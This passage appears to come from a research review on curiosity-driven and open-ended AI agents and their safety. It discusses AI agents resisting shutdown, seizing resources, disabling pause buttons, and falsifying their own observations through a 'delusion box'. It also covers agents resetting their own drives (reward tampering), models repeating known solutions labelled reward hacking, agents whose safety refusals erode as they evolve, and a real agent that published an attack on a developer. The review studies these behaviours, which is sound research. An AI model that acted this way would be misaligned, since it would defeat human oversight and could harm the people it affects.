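*TerraLingua* (2026) tested the effect of motivational instructions more directly. It simulates a 50-by-50 grid in which 20 language-model agents look for food, talk, steal or share energy, and have offspring. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Agents can also leave notes for others to read, edit and build on, so knowledge can outlast the agent that found it. All the agents use the same 32-billion-parameter model.

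The researchers varied the end of the prompt. One version gave only the rules of the world. The standard version told agents that they had no set goal and could choose their own, and suggested exploring, cooperating and fighting, among other things. The third told agents that they were driven by a desire to create and innovate. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

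| Instruction | How long the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 1,590 steps | 2.33 |
| Choose your own goals | 1,671 steps | 5.31 |
| Create and innovate | 108 steps | 9.62 |

The agents told to create wrote the most, but they neglected food and had almost no offspring, so their populations barely outlived the first generation. Their notes were no more novel overall. Another language model scored each note for novelty against all earlier notes in the same run, and about 0.4% got a medium or high score under both the second and third instructions. This comparison even gives the creative agents an advantage, because writing something new is easier when there are few earlier notes.

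The agents with only the rules lived almost as long as those with the standard instruction, but they wrote less than half as much and built less on earlier notes. So a few sentences about motivation made a large difference in *TerraLingua*, while removing the description of Eko made no clear difference on the island. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the island researchers compared the range of activities, not the amount, and Opus 4.7 may need less encouragement than the smaller model.

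Access to other agents' notes also mattered. When agents could write notes but not read any, populations lasted even longer, 2,251 steps on average, but each agent wrote only 3.29 notes, and the notes rarely built on earlier ones. Motivation affected accumulated knowledge only through a shared record that other agents could extend.

*TerraLingua* doesn't include a population without any suggestion of curiosity. In one version, the agents were given only the rules instead of the standard instruction, but they still had assigned personality traits, including a scale from "routine-oriented" to "curious, imaginative, novelty-seeking". Another version removed the personalities but kept the standard instruction, and no version removed both. All the agents also had to find food, which gave them a reason to explore other than curiosity. The study counted notes, many of them greetings or lists of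 food locations, but didn't test whether agents became more skilled.

### Choosing goals differently from people

If language models have absorbed human curiosity, they might choose what to learn as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients, and then saw whether the guess was right. Some recipes contained parts of others. The game ended with a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes a player could work out from the rest. People got no extra pay for learning recipes.

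People made many mistakes at first, gradually learned the recipes, and then often practised them in rotation. They were right on 40% of their turns during the game and on 64% of questions about the six potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, as did Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people.

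Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly all six recipes, chose easy and hard potions about as often as people did, and sometimes practised in rotation. But its choices varied less across its 50 runs than people's choices varied from one person to another.

Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. The term is a little harsh, since a player who wants to brew as many potions as possible should repeat a recipe that works. But the repetition does show that a model can be able to learn more without doing so. The people had no more reason than the models to learn the other recipes, and most of them learned some anyway.

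The difference was fairly robust. Asking the models to act like the human participants changed little. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the drop in GPT-5's and Qwen3's test scores but didn't remove it. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the potions with gymnastic moves or invented words. However, the models are from 2025, and the main experiment used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the results may not apply to newer models allowed to reason more.

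This is a problem for systems such as *OMNI*, which rely on a language model to judge what is interesting. It also makes the island result harder to generalize. The choice of model seems to heavily influence whether an agent without a task broadens its knowledge or repeats what already works.

### Five conditions for a curious agent

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, whose authors include Schmidhuber, argues that current language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity at all. Once training ends, a model is a fixed rule for turning a context into probabilities for the next token. Adding randomness or generating many answers gives more varied output from that rule, but doesn't give the agent a better picture of its surroundings. The paper turns the classic ingredients of computational curiosity into four conditions that an agent must meet to count as curious, and adds a fifth for open-ended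 curiosity:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it happened.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

Suppose an agent is studying a new material. If it thinks up many varied experiments and runs them in any order, it is only sampling. A curious agent would keep track of several competing explanations, work out what each one predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

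By this standard, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, isn't curious. A language model proposes tasks for it and writes programs to carry them out, and Voyager saves the working programs in a library for later use. But no part of Voyager checks predictions about how the world will respond, so it can't choose actions by how much they would improve those predictions.

An agent doesn't need to change its weights to qualify. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* accepts that WorldLLM, a system from 2025, meets the first four conditions with a fixed language model. WorldLLM keeps hypotheses about its environment in plain English, revises them after each round of observations, and seeks out events that its hypotheses predict badly. The island agents also kept hypotheses in writing, so their fixed weights don't rule them out.

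| Condition | Evidence from the island | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the environment | An agent predicted the heights of throws before making them | In recorded cases |
| Improves from observation | Experienced agents did better, but nobody measured their prediction errors | Probably |
| Acts in order to learn | An agent made a throw to test its own guess, but many activities taught it little | Not demonstrated |
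| Retains the improvement | Skills survived the hourly resets and disappeared when researchers erased the notes | Yes, for skills |
| Chooses what to investigate | Agents picked their own projects, though most had a prompt that encouraged exploring | Largely |

The third condition is the hardest to judge. The agent that threw a cube while falling seems to have acted in order to learn, since it wrote beforehand that it wanted to test its idea about inherited speed. But the researchers selected this episode because it was such a good example, and an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its action. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* recommends concluding that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", rather than that the agent isn't curious.

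The paper also suggests testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task. On the island, researchers could give an agent two equally easy ways to raise a cube, one familiar and one untried. If it regularly chose the untried one, and stopped when researchers disabled whatever made it seek information, that would be good evidence for the third condition. The disabling step is difficult with a language model because nobody knows which part to disable.

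A strict definition of curiosity makes it harder to argue that learning requires it. If the island agents aren't curious, they gained useful skills over 30 hours without curiosity. If they are, a model can become curious through general training, perhaps with some encouragement in the prompt. In both cases, the learning the researchers observed didn't require a programmed drive. Learning that continues for years could still require curiosity.

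### Whether learning within the context is enough

Language models predict better as their context fills up. For example, a model that has read the results of ten throws can predict the eleventh better, even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and one could argue that it already makes an agent curious. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* concedes that in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions, but objects that it doesn't by itself direct the agent towards informative actions, and that the improvement disappears with the context. The island agents' files largely address the second objection, but not the first.

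In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) studied mathematically whether a model's in-context predictions could show which actions are informative. They assumed an ideal predictor with fixed weights that makes the best possible use of its context, and tried to turn its prediction errors into a reward for training a separate agent to explore. Ideally, the reward would equal the information gain about the environment's fixed rules.

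Plain surprise has the noisy TV problem, so Elmoznino and colleagues proposed hiding one observation, $s_t$, from the predictor and measuring how much worse it predicts everything that follows:

$$r_t = \sum_{t'>t} \left[\log \rho(s_{t'}\mid \text{history}) - \log \rho(s_{t'}\mid \text{history without } s_t)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the predictor gives to each later observation. On average, this reward equals

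$$\text{information gain} + \text{carry-over} - \text{remainder}.$$

The remainder is what someone who had seen everything that came later could still learn about the rules from $s_t$. It shrinks to zero in long runs. The carry-over doesn't shrink. It is how much $s_t$ helps predict the next observation simply because one state leads to the next.

If a lamp has a 90% chance each second of staying as it is and otherwise switches, a learner that already knows this has nothing more to learn about the lamp. But if the learner misses the lamp's state for one second, it predicts the next second less well. It therefore receives an average reward of about 0.21 bits for every look at the lamp, forever. A reward for plain surprise would be even higher, about 0.47 bits.

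Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward based on a finite number of the predictor's probabilities equals the information gain on average in every environment where chance plays a part and each state depends on the one before. But if the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a chemist tests a fresh sample each time, the carry-over is zero, and the new reward approaches the information gain as runs get longer. In controlled experiments, agents trained with such rewards learned to explore well.

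The island is the harder kind of world, because cubes stay where the agents leave them. The theorem concerns rewards for training a separate agent, so it doesn't show that agents on the island can't be curious. A language model may choose an informative experiment by reasoning about it in words, as the agent with the falling throw seems to have done. But the theorem weakens the argument that good in-context prediction is enough for curiosity. Even a perfect predictor's errors don't reliably show where there is something to learn, so the agent needs another way to decide what to try next.

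## What theory says about the safety of learners with built-in drives

A drive to find things out affects what a learner does with the resources around it and whether it lets anyone stop it, as well as how much it learns. Most theoretical work on these safety questions studies idealized agents that maximize a known quantity, often with unlimited computing power.

### Wanting knowledge for a task or for its own sake

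Suppose one block-stacking robot's goal is to build a single tower, while another's only goal is to learn. The tower robot's curiosity is instrumental, so it stops exploring when the expected benefit no longer outweighs the downsides. Finishing a tower gives the learning robot no reason to stop exploring, because its curiosity is final.

Even so, it may not explore forever. If its reward is information gain and it starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty about how its world works, it can expect to gain at most 1,000 bits ever. But it would use any amount of resources to gain the last few bits, because it has no other goal. Instrumental curiosity can be endless. A robot whose goal is to build as many towers as possible may always have a reason to study better ways of building them, like the student who keeps guessing new numbers for the money.

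What a robot does with spare resources also depends on how much they would help it achieve its goal. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis, associated with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals because these help with almost any final goal. Examples include staying in operation and acquiring resources. The learning robot could use more electricity, sensors and computers to run more experiments. The robot whose goal is a single tower needs much less, although it too might seek a camera to check that the tower is still standing.

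If switched off, the tower robot would lose its chance to finish the tower, but once the tower is finished it has little to lose. The learning robot would lose everything it could still have learned, so it has a reason to resist until there is nothing left to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its task competently. Both robots have a motive to prevent the pressing, but the learning robot will usually have it for longer.

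### Why an agent that must become optimal is in danger

Exploration can be dangerous even if the agent places no value on knowledge. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed, in every computable environment, to become optimal given the situation they have reached. They proved that if near-perfect reward forever is unattainable, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its ability.

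The reason is that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a robot averages 0.8. It has pulled a red lever five times without any benefit. In another possible world that matches everything the robot has seen, the sixth pull brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. A computer program could simulate that world, so the guarantee covers it. If the robot never pulled the lever again in the actual world, it would behave the same way in the other one and fall short by 0.2 forever, which the guarantee rules out. It therefore has to pull the lever a sixth time. The same argument applies to the seventh pull, and to any other plan that a program can describe, as long as the robot keeps getting opportunities to carry it out.

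The argument fails if the robot already collects a reward of 1 at every step, because it then loses nothing by ignoring the lever. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the robot cannot collect near-perfect reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption.

Some of the plans will be dangerous. If each attempt at a dangerous plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts, at most 0.7% after 500, and zero over infinitely many. The robot can avoid eventual destruction only if opportunities to try such plans stop arising.

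The theorem holds for any event, including harm to others. If the robot could set fire to its workshop, it will eventually either do so or permanently lose the ability, perhaps because another accident destroys it first.

An agent stuck in a trap can still be asymptotically optimal, because no agent could do better from inside the trap. Leike connected asymptotic optimality to a stricter standard, which compares the agent with one that acted perfectly from the start, but the connection holds only in environments where agents can recover from their mistakes.

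The danger comes from the amount of exploration needed to meet the optimality guarantee, not from curiosity as such. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for weakly optimal agents, which applies to opportunities that keep making up a positive share of the agent's time. It covers both Thompson sampling, which explores without any reward for information, and BayesExp, which explores to gain information.

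A Bayes-optimal planner doesn't meet the guarantee, so it can decide that exploring is no longer worth it. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A doubtful action gives nothing until some unknown step, then 1 at every step from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that this step will never come. At the start, trying the doubtful action is worth about 0.59 per step on average, with later rewards discounted, so the agent tries it. But if the action gives no reward at step 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it never will. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

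Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never give up. But the planner's caution depends on its prior. A dogmatic prior can keep it from opening a harmless box, and an overconfident one can lead it into a trap.

The theorem concerns infinite time and doesn't estimate how soon an accident will happen. It also assumes an agent that can't rule out any computable world in advance. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. An agent that assumes some facts about the world can also skip such tests, but it is no longer guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world.

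### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a dilemma they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without outside help or prior knowledge.

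Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to get help from a mentor, who might be a person. Their agent, Mentee, doesn't choose its own experiments. At each step it either takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward or lets the mentor choose. The probability that it defers to the mentor is

$$\beta_t = \sum_{m\ge 1} w_m \sum_{0\le k<m} \min\big(1,\ \eta\,V_m(h_{t-k})/m\big), \quad\text{where } w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}.$$

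Here $h_{t-k}$ is Mentee's history up to $k$ steps ago, and $V_m$ is the information it then expected to gain by letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. This includes information about both the environment and the mentor's habits. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. The weights $w_m$, each counted once for every $k$, add up to 1, and half of that total comes from $m = 1$. Including earlier values of $V_m$ gives Mentee a chance of deferring for enough steps to complete a longer exploration.

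Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting large gains in information forever. Cohen and colleagues proved that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and that it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee plans only a limited distance ahead.

Mentee's test was a 10-by-10 maze with traps. An agent that fell into one lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq), and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of its steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

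The agent Mentee uses a measure of curiosity to decide when to ask for help, and the mentor decides what to try. Its exploration is therefore as safe as the mentor's judgement, but Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs. The guarantee that Mentee will do at least as well as the mentor would hold even then, because a mentor in the same situation would do no better.

Plaut and colleagues set a stricter standard. They compared the agent with a mentor starting from the same point, so a fatal mistake keeps counting against the agent. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. They proved that its average loss and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

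The guarantee becomes very weak when situations can differ in many ways. Reducing the guaranteed limit on average loss to a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 times as many steps if situations differ along one dimension, and about $10^{22}$ times as many if they differ along ten.

### Empowerment and the off switch

An agent driven by empowerment has a more direct reason to resist shutdown. For the robot on the large grid, being switched off is worse than being in a corner, because it leaves the robot with no empowerment. If the robot foresees that someone will press the switch and can stop them, maximizing empowerment favours stopping them. This incentive persists because empowerment doesn't decline as the environment becomes familiar.

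Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent may seek power because of a built-in drive, and not only as a means to reward. If two regions offer the same immediate reward but one gives the agent more control, a reward maximizer might be indifferent between them, while an agent with a drive for empowerment would, by definition, prefer the one with more control.

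They also claim that AIXI, which maximizes only reward, ends up maximizing empowerment. Their argument for this is less convincing. It uses an estimate of empowerment that equals the true value minus a penalty for the difference between a learning agent's policy and the optimal one. The penalty shrinks to zero as the agent learns, which shows that the estimate becomes accurate, but not that the agent moves to places where its true empowerment is higher. The case that reward maximizers seek power still depends on instrumental convergence.

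### Maximizing people's empowerment instead

Salge and Polani (2017) proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with the principle that robots should look after people's empowerment (their influence over what happens next) as well as their own. An injured or trapped person has less of this influence, so such a robot has a reason to keep people safe even without knowing what they want. Salge and Polani consider a kill switch a crude safety measure because a robot may be doing something vital when someone presses it.

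One objection is that the empowerment formula doesn't measure whether people can get what they want. Suppose a person has two buttons. In one case, each button reliably produces its own result. In the other, each button gives one of two results with equal chance, and all four results are different. The person's empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the result always reveals which button they pressed. But they can reliably get a particular result only in the first case. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also objects that empowerment is hard to compute.

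Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on goals. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. With their preferred setting, the person's power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2.$$

Ignoring the discount, the reliable buttons give $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. The coin-tossing buttons give $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

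This measure can account for human mistakes. A robot that maximizes it would avoid offering people too many options and would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot would most likely ask for confirmation once before obeying.

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It also disables the pause button if it predicts that people will press either button too often, or if they would lose too much power without its help. People who depend heavily on the robot would therefore have more trouble stopping it, although they may have the most to lose if it malfunctions.

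Heitzig and Potham warn that the robot might deceive people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than people do, for instance through research that only it can understand. Their analysis relies on small models and informal reasoning, so it is unknown how such a robot would behave among real people.

An assistant that serves only one person can also take power from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with boxes and walls. An assistant that moves a box out of the user's way may block the bystander with it. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't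 always do more harm, and how often the bystander lost empowerment varied greatly with the assistant's objective. The bystander followed a fixed rule, so the experiment doesn't show how people would adapt or object.

Heitzig and Potham address this problem by including everyone in the objective and giving more weight to people with little power. At one setting of their formula, if four people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for three of them could make up for the fourth losing that bit. But the robot would still need a good model of how people behave, and someone would have to decide who counts as a person.

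### Agents that falsify their own observations

An agent can also satisfy a drive by changing what it sees. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The paper examines which of four idealized agents would use the box, and then what would change if the environment could alter the agent's code.

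| Agent | What it maximizes | Use of the box | If its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to the maximum | Acts only to survive |
| Goal seeker | Signs that it reached its goal | Fakes the signs | May first look for a safe place |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Makes its observations predictable | Must choose between faking observations and watching for danger |
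| Knowledge seeker | The number of possible worlds it rules out | Avoids constant use | Protects itself but keeps investigating |

The reward seeker can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do so by the time it is 67% sure. After that, the original task no longer matters to it, but it still has a reason to stop anyone from changing its code.

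The knowledge seeker avoids the box because real observations can help it distinguish between possible worlds that contain the box, and the false ones can't, since it wrote the program that produces them.

Ring and Orseau call most of these results "arguments" because they aren't full proofs. Their result about the knowledge seeker applies to an agent that already knows its environment well enough to plan perfectly. This agent also seeks entropy, so it can be drawn to noise when its environment is truly random.

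They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. But this is a narrow kind of safety, since an agent that never deceives itself may still run experiments that people would forbid, and it will try to survive so that it can run more.

### When the trained agent's goal differs from its reward

Most of these arguments assume an agent that, by definition, maximizes a given quantity. Developers can't specify a neural network's goal so directly. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but several different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related problem, in which an agent's reasoning creates other optimizers whose goals conflict with the agent's.

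A robot trained with a curiosity bonus might aim to gain knowledge or only to build towers, or it might have no goal, just a habit of picking up unfamiliar objects. A robot rewarded only for building towers might come to value exploration for its own sake because exploring often led to rewards, much as evolution seems to have made animals curious.

The choice of drive therefore doesn't reliably predict how safe the trained agent will be. An agent might resist being switched off or accept it, whether or not it was trained with an empowerment bonus. An agent trained with rewards may have no interest in the reward signal itself, so it might ignore a delusion box. But if it wants to build towers, it may try to take control of its own training, because further training could change what it wants. Similarly, rewarding an agent for increasing people's empowerment might make it want something else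 that usually accompanied that empowerment in training.

The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter is an exception. It applies to any asymptotically optimal agent, whatever its goals, because asymptotic optimality is a property of behaviour. However, ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will become optimal in every computable environment. The proofs about Mentee don't automatically apply to a network trained to imitate it, either.

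## Safety experiments and proposals for systems that keep learning

Chase Metoyer tested how an ordinary learning algorithm responds to a drive it can tamper with, which we can't learn from proofs about ideal agents. The two studies, from November 2026, used small agents in simulated grid worlds.

### A need that the agent can reset

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a drive modelled on hunger. Their task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. Each need $h$ starts at 0.5, grows slightly with every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The reward is the drop in the total drive $D$:

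$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2, \qquad r^{i}_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

The drive starts at 0.75. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 this way. Some researchers consider such capped rewards safer than rewards an agent can increase forever.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns 0.75 immediately, but later resets gain almost nothing. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, the drive climbs back to about 0.012 after ten steps, and another reset only regains the reward lost during that climb. Reaching the goal quickly earns almost 1 point, so the best plan is to reset once or twice and still solve the task. Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts, and in every one, solving the task earned more than any behaviour that didn't solve it.

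Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Without the reset, 71 of 80 runs solved the task, compared with 2 of 80 with the reset. On a second task, which involved a key, a locked door and a ball, 20 of 20 runs succeeded without the reset and 0 of 20 succeeded with it.

Most of these agents never learned the task, so they didn't abandon it for an easier reward. Almost all of them reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. The agents ended up acting almost at random. When needs grew slowly, they used the reset less often than they would have by chance.

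Metoyer suspects that random behaviour already earned too much reward. An agent that picks randomly among its seven actions resets its needs about 91 times in 640 steps, which should earn it most of the 0.75. These frequent small rewards may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation.

In one version of the experiment, Metoyer also charged the agent for each reset:

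| Reward during training | Runs that solved the task | Average success rate over training |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 11 of 20 | 0.438 |
| Task and drive, no reset available | 20 of 20 | 0.901 |
| Task and drive, free reset | 1 of 20 | 0.042 |
| Task and drive, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 |
| Task and drive, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 |
| Task and drive, reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 |

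The drive helped a great deal when the agent couldn't reset it, but was worse than no drive when resets were free.

### Searching for a better drive

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether an automated search would find drives that avoid this problem. Each candidate had four needs: seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and changing doors or boxes. Twelve numbers set how much each need mattered, how far an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. The search program tried 120 candidates on two tasks, and Metoyer retested the best three to choose a winner.

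The winning drive also helped on a new task with several doors. With it, the average success rate over training was 0.457, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone and 0.064 with a novelty bonus. But only 4 of 20 runs fully solved the task, while all 20 did with a hand-designed drive that rewarded picking up the key and opening the locked door.

Metoyer then added a free reset to one of the two tasks used in the search. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents with only the task reward had reached in separate runs. The search couldn't reject drives vulnerable to the reset because its worlds didn't include one. Metoyer recommends including known exploits in such searches, but this won't protect against exploits that nobody has anticipated.

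Grid worlds are useful here because one person can run hundreds of experiments and work out how well an agent could have done. Metoyer could therefore show that the first study's failures came from the learner, since the reward favoured solving the task. The studies refute the idea that capping a drive is enough to make it safe, but they don't show how often larger systems would fail this way. The reset was one of only seven actions and always available, whereas a robot might need considerable skill to interfere with its own reward. A more capable learner might also discover that it should reset once and then solve the task.

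### Adding a drive without changing the best behaviour

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add a reward that doesn't change which behaviour is best. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential is the number of blocks in the robot's tower, and $\gamma$ is 1. The robot gains a point for adding a block and loses a point for removing one, so adding and removing the same block repeatedly gains it nothing. If it got a point for every block it placed and never lost any, it could earn points forever by building and dismantling the same tower. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer robot with this kind of flaw, which was rewarded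 for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

Over an episode of $N$ steps, all the terms cancel except those for the first and last states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's behaviour doesn't affect the starting state. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, every behaviour gets the same total extra reward, so the extra reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

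Most curiosity bonuses don't have this form, but Forbes and colleagues found a simple way to convert them. The program gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts their total at the last step, adjusted for discounting. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a robot that received bonuses of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.032 would have 0.122 subtracted at the end. The bonuses can still guide early learning because the agent takes a long time to connect them with the deduction. In two small grid worlds, the method kept agents from settling on worse behaviour and sometimes sped up learning. The proof covers only bonuses that depend on what has already happened, which excludes most versions of empowerment.

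Even if a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, the agent may not learn that behaviour. Metoyer's drive almost has the potential-based form, with $\Phi = -D$, but it ruined learning when agents could reset the drive.

Potential-based shaping also needs a task reward. If the drive is the agent's only reward, every behaviour earns the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer exploring to standing still. The method can make a curiosity bonus safer as a training aid, but it can't give an agent a lasting reason to learn.

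### When a safety test goes out of date

Developers can test the safety of each new version of an ordinary model before they release it. But a continual learner keeps changing during use, through its weights or its stored memory, so the system people are using may differ from the one that passed. If it directs its own learning, it also helps choose what will change it next. A curious system is especially likely to leave the situations the test covered, because it has little left to learn from them.

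Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the problem formally. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from an output $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm they will accept. A safety certificate issued at time $t$ fails if one output, $A_u$, stays within this limit but a later one, $A_v$, exceeds it:

$$R_t(A_u) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_v), \qquad u < v.$$

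Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are especially exposed to this, because by definition they keep producing things that are harder to predict. But unpredictable outputs aren't necessarily harmful; AlphaGo surprised experts without endangering anyone. Novelty makes harm harder to rule out in advance, but the possible damage depends on what the system can do.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a test result can go out of date. Its coding agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model, and saved lessons from its earlier attempts at fixing software. Before it had saved any lessons, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused only 54.4%, although the model's weights hadn't changed. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The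 drop in refusals may partly reflect the amount of coding advice in the prompt rather than its content.

The researchers chose that agent's tasks, so the result doesn't show what happens when a learner chooses its own. *Absolute Zero*, which writes its own puzzles, comes closer. Shao and colleagues found that models trained this way scored lower on safety tests. When they repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 steps. They only compared models before and after training, so they didn't show whether human-written puzzles would have had the same effect.

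Another case comes from real use, but its cause is less certain. In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a software developer who had rejected its code. A file describing the agent's character included an instruction not to back down and ended with an invitation to update the file as it learned who it was. The developer's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's instruction or approval. The operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had entered the file. The agent may have written them itself, but nobody has established this.

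Repeating safety tests as a system changes would catch a gradual decline like the one in *Absolute Zero*. But a fixed test can miss dangers from abilities the system gained after researchers designed the test.

### Positions on building open-ended systems

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) see a basic tension between control and creativity. Designers ordinarily try to turn what they want directly into a training score, but in open-ended search they can only guess which conditions will lead to something useful, so they have less control over the result. Evolution, for example, selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and devote themselves to art or science. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that nearly everything of moral worth came from people's ability to go beyond what evolution selected for.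 Tying an agent strictly to its designers' incentives might therefore prevent some of the best results.

This example is less comforting for developers, who would be in evolution's position. An open-ended system could depart from their purposes, as people departed from what evolution selected for, without adopting values that anyone would endorse. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know whether creativity and control can be reconciled, and they give examples of both success and failure. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged the environment without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers suggest copying an open-ended search partway through, continuing each copy with different random choices, and measuring how far the results diverge.

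Hughes and colleagues want researchers to develop safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on a system's design. Their definition supports this view, since it counts a system as open-ended for people only if they can learn from what it produces. A system that people can no longer understand therefore doesn't qualify. They favour systems that teach people about their discoveries and point out important surprises. This would help people supervise such systems, but understanding a discovery doesn't make it safe, since a clear recipe for a poison is still dangerous. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

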